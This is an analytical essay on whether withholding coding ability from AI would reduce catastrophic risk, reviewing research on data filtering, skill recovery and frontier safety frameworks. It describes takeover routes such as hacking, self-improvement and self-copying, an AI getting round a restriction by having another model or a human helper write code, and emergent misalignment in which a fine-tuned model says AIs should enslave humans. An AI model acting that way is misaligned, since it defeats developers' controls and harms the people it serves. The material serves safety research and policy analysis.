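Developers train models on code even when they aren't building a coding tool. Meta trained Llama 3 on data that was 17% code, about four times the share in Llama 2. Many developers believe that training on code helps a model learn to reason. If they are right, an AI trained without code would be worse at many other tasks too, and few companies would want to build it.

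In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this belief on small models. Six of their models had 470 million weights each and trained on the same amount of material, but the share of code ranged from none to all of it. The model trained without code scored zero on programming tests. The model trained on 25% code was the best at reasoning in ordinary language, scoring 3.4% higher than the one without code (a relative gain, so a score of 50 would become 51.7). It scored 3.4% lower on general knowledge, presumably because code had replaced text containing facts.

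The order of training also mattered. A model trained on code first and then mostly on text was 8.8% better at reasoning than one trained on the same amount of text alone. That gain is useful, but it is much smaller than the difference between a safe AI and a dangerous one.

Other experiments had broadly similar results. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) found that adding code improved performance on most reasoning tasks, including ones unrelated to programming. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) separated the effect of adding code from the effect of having less text. It found that code improved performance on mathematics and on tasks that need a structured answer, but worsened it on some tasks that test grammar or knowledge of the world.

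Code may matter more for using tools. To use a tool, a model usually has to write its request in a strict format full of brackets, quotation marks and colons. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a study of small models, argues that this format is common in code and rare in prose, so models trained mostly on prose struggle to produce it. If that's right, withholding code would also make an AI worse at operating existing software, the second rung of the ladder from words to AI research. But engineers could get around this with a harness that accepts requests in plain English.

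All of these models were tiny by current standards. Leading models also practise on programming problems late in training, because a computer can check the answers. None of these experiments measured what a model would lose without that practice, and the loss could be much larger than a few percent.

A developer could instead remove the ability to code from a finished model. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026) identified a small set of weights that coding seemed to depend on and disabled them in three models. Scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, fell to zero, but the models still worked as language models. Disabling the same number of other, similarly large weights didn't have this effect. Scores on a test of school mathematics also fell in every condition, so the weights that support coding also seem to support some mathematics.

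### Keeping an ability out by filtering

The best-studied way to keep an ability out of a model is to remove the relevant documents before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version they then used a small classifier to pick out the flagged documents that were safe to keep. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining documents and found no loss of ability outside biology.

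They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. The filtered models still did badly after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of the missing material. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Two other studies suggest that filtering works better as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models would have needed 7,000 times as much computing power to match unfiltered models on medicine. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew from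 50 million weights to 5 billion. They suggest that small models mostly learn how language works, which they can learn from any text, while larger models learn more about specific subjects.

Programming would be much harder to filter out of training data than weapons biology. Dangerous facts about viruses appear in a small number of specialised documents, but code appears in textbooks, forum posts, emails and web pages. A filter would miss some of it, and the model could learn from what was missed. Roland and colleagues tested an ordinary filter with only half of their training data labelled. It let through enough that the model knew the withheld subjects about as well as a normal model does after 85% of its training.

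Roland and colleagues have a partial remedy for this. They gave the model a small removable module for each sensitive subject and trained each module mainly on material about its subject. Once a module had begun to specialise, it also absorbed much of what the model learned from unlabelled documents. With half the labels missing, switching the modules off left the model at the equivalent of 60% of normal training, which is better than 85% but still leaves it with substantial knowledge of the sensitive subjects.

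One of the modules held knowledge of Lisp, a fairly rare programming language. The rest of the model still learned from code in other languages, so the experiment shows that a developer can withhold some knowledge of one language, but not the ability to program in general. Roland and colleagues warn that when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with wanted ones, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

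### How quickly the ability comes back

The closest thing to a test on code is *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026). Marosi and Antal trained a model with 7 billion weights on text from which they had removed 97% of the usual material in the programming language Rust, then continued its training on unfiltered text.

| Measure | Filtered model | Unfiltered model |
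|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting Rust terms, before Rust returned | 52% | 76% |
| Rust programs that compiled, before Rust returned | 18% | 45% |
| Rust programs that compiled, after further training | 37% | 41% |

A program that compiles can run, though it may still do the wrong thing. The further training used up to 13% as many tokens as the model's whole training. Half of the gap in predicting Rust terms closed much sooner, after 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

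The filtered model already knew other programming languages, so a model that had never seen any code would probably learn more slowly. But Marosi and Antal's chess experiments suggest that it wouldn't start from nothing. They trained chess models only on games in which neither player ever gives check, then showed them positions in which a king was in check. The models ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games.

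In a separate experiment, Marosi and Antal trained chess models on games that included checks, but the training procedure ignored the models' predictions of how to reply to a check. They then taught these models either the real rule about check or a scrambled version that was equally hard for a new model to learn. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. The earlier training had evidently prepared them for the real rule in particular, not just made them faster learners in general.

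This is compatible with the finding that filtering works better at larger scales. As a filtered model improves, it falls further behind an unfiltered model on the withheld skill, because the unfiltered model gets more out of the examples. But the filtered model also becomes able to learn the skill from fewer examples. A developer that finds a filtered model very bad at programming therefore shouldn't conclude that it would be slow to learn, since in these experiments a model's score on the withheld skill was a poor guide to how much data it would need.

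AprilSR's prediction looks fairly good on this evidence, though the model has to get hold of some examples. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues think that finding good material might be the main obstacle for an attacker, since a fairly harmless set of documents and test questions cost over $200,000 to produce. Finding material is no obstacle for code, since Aryabumi and colleagues used 139 billion tokens of publicly available code, more than 460 times the amount that the filtered biology models resisted. Anyone who can download a model's weights and rent some chips could start teaching it to program. If the developer keeps the weights private, only the developer or someone who steals them can do this.

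### A manual, or another model

Even if nobody changes an AI's weights, it might still learn from what it reads while working. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions about dangerous biology along with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. The filter had kept the facts out of the weights but hadn't affected the models' ability to use facts in text they were given. An agent with a web browser can find text for itself.

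Learning a skill from a manual is harder than answering a question from a passage, though. The closest test of that kind of learning used Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reports that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it only on English text from before 1931, when there were no programming languages. They then showed it a few example Python functions and asked it to write another.

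The model sometimes succeeded. *Introducing talkie* gives an example in which the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write one that decodes it. Its answer was nearly a copy of the first function, with a plus sign changed to a minus sign. The researchers gave each model 100 attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

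Changing one sign is much simpler than writing an attack program, but it shows that a model can write a correct program from a few examples without having learned any programming in training. A more capable model with a full manual would presumably manage more complex programs, especially if its harness let it run them and read the error messages. So a developer that wants to keep an AI from programming has to control what the AI can read and run as well as what it trains on.

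An AI that never learned to write code could still have another model write the program, either directly or through a human helper. Withholding the ability from one AI would therefore achieve little unless the developer also kept that AI away from every coding agent and from anyone willing to pass messages to one.

### Would an AI without code have better motives?

One experiment might seem to give a separate reason to keep AI away from code. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans.

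The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm its user. Code itself doesn't seem to have been the cause, since models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a security class.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect without any code by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned. An AI that had never seen a program could therefore pick up bad motives from other text, such as bad medical advice.

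Filtering training data is also less reliable for removing motives than for removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on text with toxic material removed were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. They suspect that models learn facts from a few precise documents, but can develop tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime without such documents. Withholding code might limit what a hostile AI could do, but there's little reason to expect it to make the AI less hostile.

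### How much of the risk would disappear

To judge withholding as a policy, it helps to put its benefit in one number:

share of risk removed = 1 − (total risk without code ÷ total risk with code).

Risk here means the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI over some fixed period. The strict claim, that no catastrophe is possible without the ability to write code, implies that withholding this ability would remove all of the risk. The policy could be well worth adopting even if it removed a much smaller share.

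The numbers in this example are invented to show how the measure works.

| Route | Risk with code | Risk without code |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and self-improvement | 6% | 1% |
| Persuasion | 1% | 0.8% |
| Weapons | 2% | 1.5% |
| Total | 9% | 3.3% |

The share of the risk removed is 1 − 3.3/9, or about 63%. Adding the routes' probabilities slightly overstates the total, because two catastrophes could happen in the same period, but treating the routes as independent still gives 63%.

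That result depends heavily on the assumption that hacking and self-improvement are the greatest danger. Suppose instead that persuasion carries a 6% risk and hacking and self-improvement carry 1%, and that withholding code reduces each route by the same proportion as before. The total risk then falls from 9% to about 6.5%, a reduction of only 28%. Two people could agree on how code affects each route and still disagree about whether to withhold it, because one worries more about gradual disempowerment than about hacking.

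The calculation also assumes that every developer withholds the ability to write code and that the models don't regain it. If the developers who take part account for only a fifth of the risk, they would remove about 13% of the total risk in the first example. The true figure could be lower, since customers who want a coding agent would buy one from another developer.

If an AI that can't write code is also worse at mathematics and at using tools, some of the reduction in risk comes from its being a weaker AI. A developer could get that part of the benefit by training a smaller model. Measuring the effect of withholding code alone would require comparing two AIs that differ only in their ability to write code. The experiments on separating coding from other abilities suggest that nobody knows how to build such a pair at the level of today's leading models.

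### What companies and the EU watch for

Companies and regulators show which dangers they take seriously through their rules, though they don't publish estimates like those in the table. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each describe model abilities that call for extra protection. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, names risks that the makers of the most capable models should assess. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with EU law.

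| Danger | OpenAI (2025) | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (2025) | EU code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Tracked | Watched, without a threshold, in 2025 | Tracked | Named risk |
| AI doing AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Tracked | Possible source of loss of control |
| Self-copying | Under research | Dropped from thresholds in 2026 | No separate level | Possible source of loss of control |
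| Biological weapons | Tracked | Threshold | Tracked | Named risk |
| Persuasion | Removed in 2025 | No threshold in 2024 | Tracked as manipulation | Named risk |

They all look at what an AI could do with the ability to write code, and none of them treats the general ability as a danger. That makes sense for companies whose models already write most of their software.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU agree most about biological weapons, where code is least necessary, and largely agree about AI research, where it is most necessary. They disagree about persuasion. OpenAI decided to deal with it through rules on how customers use its products, and Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the ability was too poorly understood to include in its framework. Google DeepMind and the EU added it to theirs. An AI that was excellent at persuasion but couldn't program might therefore reach none of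 the thresholds in OpenAI's framework, while Google DeepMind would have to examine it closely.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also lowered the status of self-copying. Air and colleagues describe how Anthropic first listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and removed it from that set of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases. There is a case for this, since the danger of a copy depends on what it does next. But the companies made these changes while models were getting much better at copying themselves.

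Gradual disempowerment fits none of these lists well. The EU's "loss of control" means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. In the gradual scenario, each AI may do exactly what its owner wants while people still lose control of the economy as a whole. Someone who thinks this is the most likely route to catastrophe would expect little protection from any of these rules, or from a ban on AI-written code.

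### What it would cost

Companies probably wouldn't all withhold the ability to write code voluntarily, because it is one of the most profitable uses of AI. Withholding it would also hinder safety work, as Not Relevant pointed out in the same post where they called code generation necessary for takeover. They expected nearly every practical plan for making advanced AI safe to need some "program verification", meaning checks that a program does what people want and nothing terrible. AI tools that read code could do some of this checking, including on programs written by other AIs.

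The need for AIs that can program has grown since 2022. No team of people can carefully read a million lines of software written by an AI, and an AI that can't program can't read it for them. Safety research also consists largely of writing programs. O'Brien and colleagues needed software to filter their data and to train and attack their models. Defenders also use programming skills to find and repair flaws before intruders find them.

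The measure should include these losses. If poorer checking and weaker defences made every remaining risk 1.5 times as large (again an invented figure), the total without code in the first example would rise from 3.3% to about 5%, and the share of risk removed would fall from 63% to 45%. If the safety benefits of code were large enough, withholding it could even increase the total risk. This seems most likely if careful developers withhold code while careless ones don't, because the careful ones would then face other people's coding agents without any of their own.

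Withholding only knowledge of cyberattacks would avoid some of these problems. With removable modules like those of Roland and colleagues, a company could switch that knowledge off for most customers and on for trusted defenders, while everyone kept ordinary programming. That could make criminal hacking harder with modest drawbacks. It would do much less to limit AI self-improvement, because the company's own researchers, who use AI to build the next model, would have the most complete access.

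People who share AprilSR's view that general ability is the real danger tend to want a broader restriction. If Anyone Builds It's *Why a research ban?* argues for making it illegal to publish any better AI algorithms, because nobody knows how few breakthroughs separate current systems from ones that can do AI research themselves. It suggests that a law would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and that police would deal with the rest. Such a ban wouldn't depend on separating coding from other abilities, but governments would have to agree to it and enforce it, whereas a single company could withhold coding immediately.
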